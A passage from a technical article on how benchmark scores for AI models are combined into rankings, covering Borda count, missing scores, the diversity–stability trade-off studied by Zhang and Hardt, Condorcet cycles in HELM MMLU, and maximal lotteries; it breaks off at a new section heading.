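| Clustering, English only | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for classification, but it can change the ranking considerably for retrieval. English had the lowest correlations overall. It also has the most datasets, which leaves more room for rules to disagree. German, Hindi and Spanish each have only one clustering dataset, so any reasonable rule gives the same order. This agreement is not evidence that the ranking is reliable, since a second dataset might rank the models quite differently.

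One model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was robust in all five languages that the study examined in detail (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish). Robustness here meant ranking in the top ten, which the models that the study highlights did in six or seven of the nine categories. No model consistently ranked first in more than two categories. The finding therefore supports calling llama-embed-nemotron-8b a safe general choice, but it doesn't show that the model is the best in most categories.

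### Missing scores

The equivalence between win rate, mean rank and Borda count also assumes that every model has a score on every task, which is rarely true of published results. Before HELM, the 30 models had been tested on sets of tasks with little overlap, so the HELM team ran them all on the same scenarios to get a complete score matrix.

If a score is still missing, HELM's formula leaves out that scenario for that model and averages over the rest. Perlitz and colleagues show that this can reward omissions, using an example in which one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, for a mean of 0.6, and another has 0.8 on all three. If the first model's developers don't report the third result, its mean rises to 0.9 and it overtakes the second. Averaging scores instead of win rates has the same weakness if evaluators skip the gaps, and can be even more sensitive to them,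 because omitting a difficult task removes a low score from the average.

Himmi and colleagues, in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023), developed a version of Borda count for incomplete results. It treats the available scores on a task as a partial ranking and considers every complete ranking compatible with it. Suppose a task has A ahead of B and no score for C. Three complete rankings fit: C, A, B; A, C, B; and A, B, C. If all three are equally likely, A gets 1⅔ points on average, C gets 1 and B gets ⅓. A still gets more points than B, and C gets the average for the task.

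In the example from Perlitz and colleagues, the first model would get a win rate of about 0.5 on the dataset it omitted. Its mean would be 0.77, just below its rival's 0.8, so the omission would no longer put it first. It would still gain, because its mean with every score reported is 0.6. The method in effect assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. That is reasonable if nobody has yet run the test, but not if the developers ran it and left out a result they disliked. Counting every missing score as a last place would remove the incentive to hide bad results, but it would also penalise models that nobody could afford to test in full.

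## Eighteen benchmarks tested: diversity against stability

How far a ranking can move depends on the benchmark as well as the aggregation rule. Zhang and Hardt measured this for eighteen benchmarks in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Arrow's theorem shows that some condition must fail but not how badly, and it does not cover cardinal rules, so they defined their own measures. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree, and sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move while each task's ranking of the compared models stays the same. They found that the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, and concluded that a benchmark becomes less stable as it becomes more diverse.

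### Measuring disagreement between tasks

Diversity is based on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Take m models and n tasks, and let R(i) be the sum of model i's ranks over all the tasks. If the tasks agree, one model collects all the first places and another all the last places, so the sums are far apart. If they disagree, good and bad ranks cancel out and the sums bunch around their average, n(m + 1)/2. W divides the actual spread by the largest possible one:

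W = 12 × Σ (R(i) − n(m + 1)/2)² / (n²(m³ − m))

diversity = 1 − W

(The formula that Zhang and Hardt print subtracts the total of the rank sums instead of their average, which must be a slip. They also use the letter W for diversity itself.)

In the original four-task example, the rank sums are 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. Their average is 8 and the squared deviations add up to 8, so W is 12 × 8 / (16 × 24) = 0.25 and diversity is 0.75. For tasks P, Q and R, whose majority preferences form a cycle, every model has a rank sum of 6, so W is 0 and diversity is 1.

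The figures are easier to interpret through a standard identity. Without ties,

diversity = (1 − average correlation) × (n − 1)/n

where the average is over the rank correlations of all pairs of tasks. Zhang and Hardt describe a diversity of 1 as the value for random rankings, but this holds only for suites with many tasks. Random rankings have an average correlation of about 0, so their expected diversity is 0.99 with 100 tasks, 0.83 with six and 0.67 with three. The number of tasks therefore affects comparisons between suites. An average correlation of 0.5 means a diversity of 0.33 in a suite of three tasks and 0.49 in a suite of 57.

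### Two distances between rankings

Zhang and Hardt use two distances to measure how much a ranking has changed. Their version of Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that change order, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. In the comparison of GLUE rankings above, a tau of 1 meant perfect agreement, and a distance of 0.11 corresponds to 0.78 on that scale. The maximum rank change (MRC) is the largest number of places that any model moves, divided by m − 1.

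Suppose a ranking changes from A, B, C to B, C, A. Two of the three pairs have changed order, so the tau distance is 0.67. A has fallen from first to last, so the MRC is 1. With many models, the two distances can be very different. If one model falls from first to last in a list of 100 and the others keep their order, the MRC is 1 but only 2 per cent of the pairs are reversed.

### Noise as a change of weights

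For suites ranked by the mean, the change that ought not to matter is label noise, as in the earlier example with a partly random answer key for T1. If a share w(j) of the items in task j keep their correct answers, model i's expected score on the task becomes

w(j) × s(i, j) + (1 − w(j)) × p(j)

where p(j) is the score that a model gets against random answers. The second term again cancels between models, and what remains is a sum of the original scores in which w(j) is the weight of task j. Adding noise to a task is therefore the same as giving it less weight, and Zhang and Hardt could calculate its effects from published scores without altering any test. Only the ratios of the weights matter, since the same amount of noise on every task leaves the ranking as it was.

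They generally require at least 1 per cent of each task's items to keep their answers, so one task can count up to a hundred times as much as another. They lower this minimum when the tasks differ greatly in spread. If scores run from 30 to 90 on one task and from 50 to 50.2 on another, the first task would still have three times the range of the second after a hundredfold reduction, and would still dominate the ranking.

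The sensitivity of a suite is the largest distance between its original ranking and any ranking that the permitted noise can produce. The calculation simplifies noise in two ways. First, it uses expected scores, whereas 99 per cent noise on a test of 1,000 questions would leave only ten informative questions, and chance would reorder the models on that test. Second, it assumes that all models score equally well against random answers, which holds for accuracy but not for every metric. On a balanced task scored by F1 against random labels, a model that labels every item positive scores about 67, and one that labels every item negative scores 0. The results are therefore best read as showing the effect of changing the weights.

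### Why disagreement makes reversals possible

Diversity and sensitivity should rise together because some set of positive task weights can reverse the order of any two models that each win at least one task. Suppose model A has a higher mean than model B. Let G be the total of A's leads on the tasks it wins, and D the total of its deficits on the tasks it loses, so that G is larger than D. If the weight of every task A wins is multiplied by a factor w between 0 and 1, A's overall lead becomes proportional to wG − D, which is negative when w is less than D/G. Such a factor exists if B wins at least one task, because D is then positive. If B wins none, no positive weights can put it ahead.

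In the four-task example, A leads B by 55 points on T1 and trails by a total of 40 on the other tasks. The ratio of deficits to leads, D/G, is 40/55, or 0.727, so noise on just over 27 per cent of T1's items puts B above A. Noise on more than 44 per cent also puts C above A. If the permitted weights differ by at most a factor of a hundred, A's rank above a rival is safe only when its leads over that rival total at least a hundred times its deficits.

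At zero diversity, every task gives the same order, so reweighting cannot reverse any pair. As diversity rises, all the tasks usually agree on fewer pairs, so more pairs can be reversed. But this does not prove that sensitivity must also rise, because a single set of weights has to reverse many pairs at once. In the example, each of the three pairs can be reversed separately, but no weights produce the order C, B, A. C passes B only if T1 has more than half the combined weight of the other three tasks, and B passes A only if T1 has less than 36 per cent of that combined weight. Reweighting can move the ranking no further than B, C, A.

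Diversity also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, which determines how much the task weights must change to reverse a ranking. Two suites can have the same model rankings, task by task, and so the same diversity, while one needs much more extreme weights than the other to change its overall ranking.

### Searching for the worst weights

Zhang and Hardt could not try every set of weights, and the ranking itself gives a search little guidance. A slight change in a weight usually leaves all the models in the same order, so it provides no clue about which direction to take. They therefore replaced the number of reversed pairs with a quantity that changes gradually, known as a loss. For each pair of models, the loss includes the lead that the original leader still has, or zero if the other model has caught up. The search proceeds as follows:

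1. Start with random weights for the tasks.
2. Calculate every model's weighted score, and from these the loss.
3. Work out how the loss would change if each task's weight rose slightly, and shift the weights in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 1,000 times.
5. Rank the models with the final weights and measure the distance from the original ranking.

The weights must always add up to 1, because otherwise the search could reduce the loss by shrinking them all. The program sets each weight in proportion to σ(θ) + ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the minimum share of unchanged items, θ is a number the search can adjust freely, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This keeps the weights within the permitted range, because the smallest can never be less than ε times the largest.

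In the four-task example with equal weights, A leads B by 3.75 points and C by 5, and B leads C by 1.25, so the loss is 10. More weight on T1 would increase the loss and more on T4 would reduce it, so the search moves weight from T1 to T4. The loss is lowest, at about 1.25, when T1 has a third of T4's weight and T2 and T3 have almost none. At that point B is ahead of A, and A and C are level. Moving more weight away from T1 would put C ahead of A, but it would also increase B's lead over C, which would raise the loss. The search may therefore report only one reversed pair, although two are possible.

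The published sensitivities are lower bounds. The permitted weights can produce every ranking that the search finds, but the search can miss the most distant one because a lower loss does not always mean more reversed pairs. As a precaution, BenchBench, the software that Zhang and Hardt released with the study, runs the search with two versions of the loss by default and keeps the better result, according to its documentation.

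### Adding models from the lower 80 per cent

Noise that preserves the order of models on each task does not change a ranking by mean win rate. For suites that use this ranking, Zhang and Hardt instead test the effect of adding models. They take the top 20 per cent of a leaderboard and rank these models by their wins against one another. They then look for the subset of the remaining 80 per cent that reorders the top group the most when added to the comparison. HELM has 67 models, so the top group has 13 and the remaining 54 form about 18 quadrillion possible subsets.

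A model is either in the subset or out of it, so the program gives each model in the pool a probability of inclusion, which it can adjust gradually. At each step, it draws a subset using these probabilities and calculates the win rates. It then adjusts the probabilities as though the win rates had depended on them directly, a technique called straight-through estimation. After 100 steps, it includes every model whose probability is above one half.

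The result is again a lower bound, because the search may miss the worst subset and reversals outside the top group don't count. A sensitivity of zero would therefore not show that a suite satisfies IIA. The search was not strictly necessary for HEIM, a family of benchmarks for text-to-image models. Its 26 models leave a pool of 21 and about 2.1 million subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all and find the exact maximum.

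Here too, a reversal can happen only if tasks rank the two models differently, because a model that beats another on every task stays ahead of it whichever models are added. The pool must also contain models that fall between the two on the right tasks, as L4 did in the nine-task example.

### What the eighteen suites showed

The suites vary widely in size:

| Suite | What it tests | Ranking rule | Tasks | Models |
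|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | language understanding | mean | 9 | 87 |
| SuperGLUE | language understanding | mean | 8 | 28 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning | mean | 27 | 107 |
| MTEB | text embeddings | mean | 56 | 83 |
| OpenLLM | knowledge, reasoning, mathematics | mean | 6 | 100 |
| MMLU | academic subjects | mean | 57 | 100 |
| VTAB | image classification | mean | 19 | 16 |
| BigCode | programming | win rate | 3 | 41 |
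| HELM (three suites) | accuracy, fairness, robustness | win rate | 14 to 16 | 67 |
| HEIM (seven suites) | image generation | win rate | 7 to 60 | 26 |

OpenLLM is the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, which averaged raw scores. The version of MTEB tested predates its move to Borda count. Six of the seven HEIM suites cover how well an image matches its description, its quality and its aesthetics, with separate suites for automatic and human ratings, and the seventh covers nudity.

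Zhang and Hardt added artificial benchmarks as controls. "Constant" has one task with random scores, copied 100 times, so it has no diversity and nothing can change its ranking. "Random" has 100 tasks with unrelated random scores. For the suites ranked by the mean, they also split ImageNet, an image recognition test with 1,000 categories, into 20 random groups of categories and treated each group as a task. The resulting ranking of 112 models barely moved even under heavy noise. This shows that the permitted noise doesn't overturn every ranking, although this one was stable because the 20 tasks rank the models in much the same way.

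Among the suites ranked by the mean, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when measured by tau distance and 0.77 when measured by MRC. Among those ranked by win rate, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The paper gives exact values for three of the suites:

| Suite | Diversity | Tau distance | MRC | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 62 places |
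| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 9 places |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 85 places |

The last column converts the MRC into places. On OpenLLM, the worst weights reverse more than half of the pairs of models, so the new ranking agrees with the original less than a randomly shuffled list would on average. Zhang and Hardt suggest that OpenLLM differs from GLUE and SuperGLUE because its tasks have less in common and because submitting a model was easier, which let in more models with unusual results.

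GLUE shows why both distances are necessary. Only 11 per cent of its pairs change order, yet one model moves 62 places. A single model that does well on a few tasks and badly on the rest could produce this result. GLUE is also an exception to the paper's statement that greater diversity "always" brings more sensitivity, since it is slightly more diverse than SuperGLUE but has a slightly lower tau distance. The difference is too small to matter much, but it shows that the relationship is only a tendency.

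For the suites ranked by win rate, the highest values the paper mentions come from HEIM's automatic ratings of aesthetics, with a tau distance of 0.4 and an MRC of 0.5. More than half of the eleven suites had an MRC of at least 0.5. The top fifth of HEIM's 26 models is only five models, so an MRC of 0.5 means that one of them moved two places, and a tau distance of 0.4 means that four of the ten pairs changed order. An MRC of 0.5 would be more serious on HELM, where the top group has 13 models and the move would be six places.

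### How much of the correlation is built in

The correlation of 0.96 is partly to be expected, because the measures of diversity and sensitivity overlap. The weights can differ by a factor of a hundred, so the search can come close to ranking the models by one task alone. It can give a single task 95 per cent of the weight on OpenLLM and 93 per cent on GLUE. Sensitivity therefore depends largely on how far the overall ranking is from that of the most unusual task, while diversity measures how far the tasks' rankings are from one another.

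Zhang and Hardt also report some results for more moderate changes in the weights. When at least 10 per cent of the items had to keep their answers, the MRC still ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 across the seven suites. When at least half had to keep them, OpenLLM had a tau distance of 0.13 and an MRC of 0.45. No task could then count more than twice as much as another, yet one model out of 100 could still move 45 places. Two reasonable designers might well differ by a factor of two about a task's importance, so this is stronger evidence of instability than the more dramatic figures for 99 per cent noise.

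All these figures describe a worst case, because the search chooses the noise on each task to change the ranking as much as possible. The study did not measure how much the ranking would change under random noise or weights chosen for ordinary reasons. A sensitivity of 0.54 therefore does not mean that OpenLLM's ranking orders half of its pairs wrongly, or that it would change that much from one month to the next. The worst-case figure is more relevant when someone has a motive to search for favourable weights, such as a company designing its own composite score for an announcement.

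The evidence from suites ranked by win rate is weaker. The eleven suites come from only three leaderboards, and the seven HEIM suites all use the same 26 models, so their results are not independent. Even with the two controls included, which makes 13 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation of 0.50 for MRC falls short, and the 0.61 for tau distance is only slightly above the threshold.

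Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores may have weakened these correlations. Kendall's coefficient needs a rank for every model on every task, so they filled the gaps in HELM and HEIM with estimates based on models that had similar results elsewhere. This probably makes tasks look more alike than they are, since it assumes that models with similar results on some tasks also have similar results on the others. The correlations may also be weak because HEIM's top group has only five models, so sensitivity can take only a few values. Another possible reason is that diversity covers all the models on a leaderboard, while sensitivity covers only the top fifth, where rankings may differ between tasks more or less than they do overall.

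"Random" lies far from the trend among these suites, which Zhang and Hardt attribute to its pool of 990 models. They infer that rankings by win rate could become less stable as leaderboards grow. This holds for the worst case with a fixed group of top models, because every subset of a small pool is also available in a larger one. Ordinary changes to a leaderboard need not become more disruptive, since the effects of new models that help different rivals can cancel out.

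### The effect of keeping only the top 100

OpenLLM is by far the most diverse of the three suites with published values, and the way its models were selected may partly explain this. It had thousands of entries, and Zhang and Hardt kept the top 100 to reduce the influence of less reliable ones. (Their text says that they did the same for MTEB, but their list of suites gives MTEB 83 models and describes the cut for OpenLLM and MMLU.)

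Keeping only the models with the highest totals makes tasks disagree more. For example, if nine models have every combination of the scores 40, 50 and 60 on two tasks, the correlation between the tasks is zero. The three models with the highest totals score 60 and 60, 60 and 50, and 50 and 60, and among these the correlation is −0.5. This happens because a model that is weak on one task can reach the top group only if it is strong on another.

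OpenLLM's diversity of 0.82 over six tasks means, by the identity given earlier, that the average rank correlation between tasks was about 0.02 for its top 100 models, compared with 0.82 on GLUE and 0.85 on SuperGLUE. The tasks therefore agreed about these models hardly more than random rankings would. Both diversity and the share of pairs open to reversal would probably be much lower on the full leaderboard, whose thousands of models range from very weak to strong.

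The contrast between OpenLLM and GLUE therefore partly reflects which models were compared, as well as how varied the tasks are. The result for the top 100 still matters because users mostly care about the leading models, and a leaderboard may reliably separate strong models from weak ones but give little information about the order of the strong ones. With only seven suites ranked by the mean, one suite at the far end of the scale can also have a large effect on the correlation.

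### How few tasks reproduce the ranking

Zhang and Hardt also asked how many tasks it takes to reproduce a suite's overall ranking. For each size from one to six tasks, they drew 1,000 random subsets, recalculated the ranking for each subset and recorded the one closest to the original. They left out BigCode, which has only three tasks. OpenLLM and HEIM's automatic quality ratings, the most diverse suites in their groups, needed the most tasks. VTAB and HEIM's human quality ratings needed fewer. Zhang and Hardt conclude that suites with low diversity may contain redundant tasks.

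This supports their interpretation of diversity, but the comparison favours small suites, as they partly acknowledge. Six tasks are all of OpenLLM but only a tenth of MTEB. A thousand draws also cover every small subset of OpenLLM, while MTEB has more than 32 million subsets of six tasks. Because a larger share of a large suite's subsets goes untested, its best subset may be closer to the full ranking than the results suggest.

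### What counts as an irrelevant change

The study adds noise to suites ranked by the mean and adds models to suites ranked by win rate. Neither rule is affected by the change tested on the other, so the results do not show which rule is more stable. Showing that would require ranking the same suite by both rules and deciding how much noise is comparable to adding a given number of models.

Arrow's theorem supports only the half of the study that concerns win rates. For the mean, Zhang and Hardt describe the link as a loose analogy with non-dictatorship, because a task has great influence on the result if the result is very sensitive to noise on that task. They also justify diversity as an approximation to universal domain, arguing that suites whose tasks disagree allow more patterns of rankings. However, diversity describes a single score matrix, while universal domain concerns every matrix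 that could occur. For example, tasks P, Q and R have the highest possible diversity in one table, but that table doesn't show how they would rank other models.

One can also dispute whether a change in the weights is irrelevant. If a task's answer key is mostly random, its scores contain less information about the models, so a user has good reason to rely on it less, even though the noise doesn't change the expected order of the models on that task. Zhang and Hardt's argument is more convincing as a criticism of equal weights, which are hard to rely on if other weights that are just as defensible give a very different ranking.

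The study found that diverse suites are less stable when tasks are noisy or models are added, but it did not test adding a task. Its tests come close to covering task removal, because complete noise on a task has the same effect as removing it. A new task, however, brings scores that no reweighting of the existing ones can reproduce. The finding therefore does not show that a suite becomes less stable each time it gains a task, even if the new task makes it more diverse.

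The claim in BenchBench's documentation that the trade-off exists "for all multi-task benchmarks" is broader than the study supports. Zhang and Hardt measured a correlation across eighteen suites, and their proof of Arrow's theorem does not establish a relationship between the measures of diversity and stability. They present BenchBench as an ongoing comparison of benchmarks that began with these suites and that other researchers can extend.

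*Metritocracy* (2025), a paper on choosing a small set of metrics to represent a larger one, cites the trade-off between diversity and stability as inherent. Gordienko and colleagues reject universal domain for benchmarks. They look for conditions that rule out cycles, and contrast this approach with Zhang and Hardt's emphasis on impossibility.

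## HELM MMLU: cyclic rankings and when they disappear

Arrow's theorem shows that troublesome combinations of rankings exist, but not how often real models produce them. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in HELM MMLU, the Stanford team's results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. For each subject, HELM records several metrics, including accuracy, the time a model takes to answer and the length of its output. The voters in this study are these metrics, not tasks. Each metric ranks the models, and an aggregation rule combines these rankings into one for the subject. A second step combines the 57 subject rankings.

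### A cycle and a reversal

Three models had these results on Formal Logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and shorter outputs count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Pairwise majority voting across the three metrics therefore produces a Condorcet cycle.

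Few users would find it hard to choose a model from this table. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although its accuracy is 25 points lower. Length is also an odd criterion for a multiple-choice test. A one-letter answer takes one byte, so Qwen1.5's second byte is probably a space or a line break. The cycle arises because every win counts the same, whatever its size. Reweighting the metrics removes the cycle only if one metric has at least as much weight as the other two together, because a different pair of metrics supports each of the three majorities.

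Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but each subject had many chances to produce one. They tried all 20 trios from a list of six metrics, and 22 models can form 1,540 trios. A subject counted as cyclic if any trio of metrics produced a cycle among any trio of models.

Borda count avoids cycles but fails independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as the results for High School World History show. When the 15 most accurate models were ordered by mean rank across accuracy, time and length, Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude-3-Opus down to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of at least one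 of the 105 pairs among the 15 most accurate models.

### Three patterns that rule out cycles

Pairwise majority fails only one of Arrow's conditions, the transitive ranking, and only when the metrics' orders produce a cycle. If such combinations of orders never occur, it meets every condition except universal domain. Gordienko and colleagues call the set of orders that the metrics produce on one subject a profile. They test profiles for three patterns that exclude cycles.

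A profile is single-peaked if the models can stand in a line such that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. The three orders on Human Aging, best first, are an example:

| Metric | Order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106 |

The profile is single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on length and GPT-3.5 on time. With three models, a profile is single-peaked exactly when some model never comes last, and here GPT-4-0613 never does. On Formal Logic, each model comes last on one metric, so no ordering makes the profile single-peaked.

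Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always yields a ranking for single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters. Let M be the median of the metrics' top models along the line. More than half of the metrics have their top model at M or to its right. These metrics all rank M above any model to its left, because M either is their top model or lies between it and the model on the left. The same argument works on the right, so M beats every other model. The profile stays single-peaked when M is removed, so one of the remaining models beats all the others, and repeating this step ranks every model. The resulting ranking agrees with every pairwise majority and therefore meets IIA.

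A profile is group-separable if any set of three or more models splits into two groups that no metric mixes. Each metric must rank one group entirely above the other, but the metrics can disagree about which group is better. Suppose L and M are large models and S and T are small ones:

| Metric | Order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | L, M, S, T |
| Time | T, S, M, L |
| Length | M, L, S, T |

Both large models rank above both small ones on two of the three metrics, so every large model beats every small one two to one. Within the groups, M beats L and S beats T, so the full ranking is M, L, S, T. Splitting the models repeatedly in this way produces a ranking whenever the number of metrics is odd.

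The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently, as with the orders X, Y, Z; X, Y, Z; and Y, X, Z. Such a profile is called distance-restricted to degree 1. All the differences must then involve the same two neighbouring models, and a majority between those two cannot create a cycle. Any such profile is also single-peaked and group-separable, so this condition never covers a case that the others miss.

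### How often the patterns occur

Gordienko and colleagues paired 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 settings. They drew the metrics from time, length and four versions of accuracy, which differ in how strictly an answer must match the expected text. Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41 per cent), group separability in 1,208 and distance-restrictedness in 461.

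These totals include settings with four or six metrics, where Black's theorem does not guarantee a ranking. With an even number of metrics, A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. The published percentages imply that 451 of the 1,426 single-peaked settings have an even number of metrics. The count also depends on tie-breaking. The researchers broke ties alphabetically for the main results, and the share fell from 41 to 30 per cent when they broke them randomly. Alphabetical order probably raises the share because it settles a tie the same way on every metric.

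The choice of metrics matters even more. For sets of three metrics, the table gives the percentage of individual profiles with each property:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority yields a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of time or length | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

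The first two rows are weak evidence about competing goals because two of the three metrics are nearly identical versions of accuracy. Those two form a majority, so the result largely matches the accuracy ranking and the third metric rarely matters.

This also weakens the comparison with chance. Gordienko and colleagues generated random profiles with the same numbers of models and metrics, and 35 per cent were single-peaked, compared with 69 per cent on HELM MMLU. For sets of three metrics, however, the random figure is 46 per cent, higher than the 40 per cent for accuracy, time and length. The published rates for random profiles imply that pairwise majority would rank between 79 and 85 per cent of them, about the same as the 81 per cent in the last row. The unusual structure on HELM MMLU comes mostly from measuring accuracy several times. When the metrics measure different things, cycles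 are about as common as by chance.

Results from two collections of tests for classifiers, PMLB and OpenML, show how much the conditions miss:

| Benchmark | Profiles | At least one condition holds | Majority yields a ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (accuracy, time, length) | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

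PMLB compares six classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. Of its 63 datasets, 7 are single-peaked, while chance would produce only one or two. OpenML compares seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and test time. None of its datasets is single-peaked, but half still have a majority ranking, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient for a ranking but not necessary.

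Since researchers can check the conditions only after collecting the results, it would be simpler to check for cycles directly. Gordienko and colleagues recommend doing so when the conditions fail, but the direct check also works when they hold. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a ranking exists, and they would be even more useful if benchmark designers had reason to expect them to hold for future models.

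The HELM MMLU results give little support for that. With three metrics, 93 per cent of profiles were single-peaked for three models but only 23 per cent for nine, and most of those 23 per cent came from sets that contained only versions of accuracy. Adding one model can create a cycle. Suppose a fourth model joins on Human Aging, with the highest accuracy, a time between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-0613, and the longest output. The new model beats GPT-4-0613 on accuracy and time, GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length, and GPT-3.5 beats the new model on time and length. The original three keep their order, as IIA requires, but the four can no longer be ranked together. A new metric can also break the single-peaked pattern, for instance if GPT-4-0613 comes last on it.

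Even where a majority ranking exists, it may depend on tiny differences. GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-3.5 on Human Aging only because its answers are 0.013 bytes shorter on average. The published figures are consistent with a test of 223 questions, which makes the total difference three bytes. Across the 3,825 HELM MMLU profiles with a majority ranking, changes of up to 5 per cent in the models' times could alter the ranking in 19 per cent of them and the winner in 8 per cent.

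The theorems also cover only the rankings within subjects. To combine the 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues choose the most central of the subject rankings, similar to taking the median of a set of numbers. This method compares whole rankings, so two models are not guaranteed to keep their order when a third is added.

### Scores that are nearly one-dimensional

Separate evidence suggests that language models' scores have a simple structure. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and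 the first three together for about 97 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

The share of variance captured by the first component depends on the models and benchmarks, as Ruan and colleagues warn. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 per cent for recent frontier models on economic benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95 per cent for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half for a broader collection of benchmarks. Preparation for particular tests may explain some of the remaining variation. According to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), scores become almost entirely one-dimensional once every model has had the same training for each test.

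Gordienko and colleagues describe single-peakedness as an ordinal counterpart to such findings, and cite Ruan and colleagues and Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). The connection is loose. If every score rose with a single ability, the models would rank in the same order on every task, which is a much stronger condition than single-peakedness. The findings also concern performance on different tests, whereas time and length helped produce the cycle on Formal Logic.

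Nearly one-dimensional scores do not even rule out cycles among tasks. Take five models and the earlier tasks P, Q and R:

| Model | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Y | 71 | 72 | 70 |
| Z | 70 | 71 | 72 |
| V | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| W | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first component captures 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet X, Y and Z form a Condorcet cycle. Most of the variance comes from the gap between strong and weak models, so a dominant first component shows that a benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones. The order of the leading models can still depend on the small amount of variance that remains.

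### When a cycle remains

A user may still be able to choose a model despite a cycle. On 21 of the 40 OpenML datasets without a full ranking, one classifier still beats all the others, and the cycles or ties occur further down. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 18 of the remaining 19 datasets, this shortlist excluded at least one classifier. The user can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy.

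*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) recommends assigning probabilities to the models instead. It again treats tasks as voters and uses a method called maximal lotteries. Imagine a game in which two players each pick a model, and a player's payoff is the number of tasks on which their model wins minus the number on which it loses. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for picking models that never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

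In the earlier nine-task example, L1 beats L2 by a margin of three tasks, L2 beats L3 by five and L3 beats L1 by one. The probabilities are therefore 5/9 for L1, 1/9 for L2 and 3/9 for L3. Adding L4, which broke the tie between L1 and L2 under Borda count, leaves them unchanged, because L4 would lose to this lottery by one task on average. Near-copies of a model cannot change the outcome for the others either. The method is also consistent across sets of tasks: if two separate sets lead to the same lottery, so does their combination. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no deterministic way of choosing winners has this property and also always selects a model that beats every rival. (The Kemeny consensus combines the two only for whole rankings.)

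They also list IIA among the method's properties, but the result they cite covers comparisons between lotteries, not a ranking of models by probability. In the example, L1 has a higher probability than L3, but L3 would win if L2 were absent.

To obtain a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove every model with a positive probability, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat. Models removed together share a level. When they applied this to eight agents on 54 Atari games, no two games produced the same order, but the majorities still formed a ranking with only one tie, between A3C and Dueling DDQN. Diverse tasks therefore don't always produce cycles. The method gave A3C a probability of 0.98 and Dueling DDQN 0.02, then reversed their order when the researchers added a human and a random player. Any split of probability between two tied agents is a maximal lottery, so both orders were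 arbitrary. In a larger test with 150 agents and 46 tasks, the agents occupied only 65 levels, so cycles or ties were common.

The probabilities can also be unstable when there is no tie. If L1 and L2 swapped places on one of the first four tasks, L1 would still beat L2, by five tasks to four, but L3's probability would fall from 33 to 14 per cent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the same instability when the mix of voters changes, and proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

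## Artificial Analysis and Epoch: what happens when tasks are added, replaced or copied

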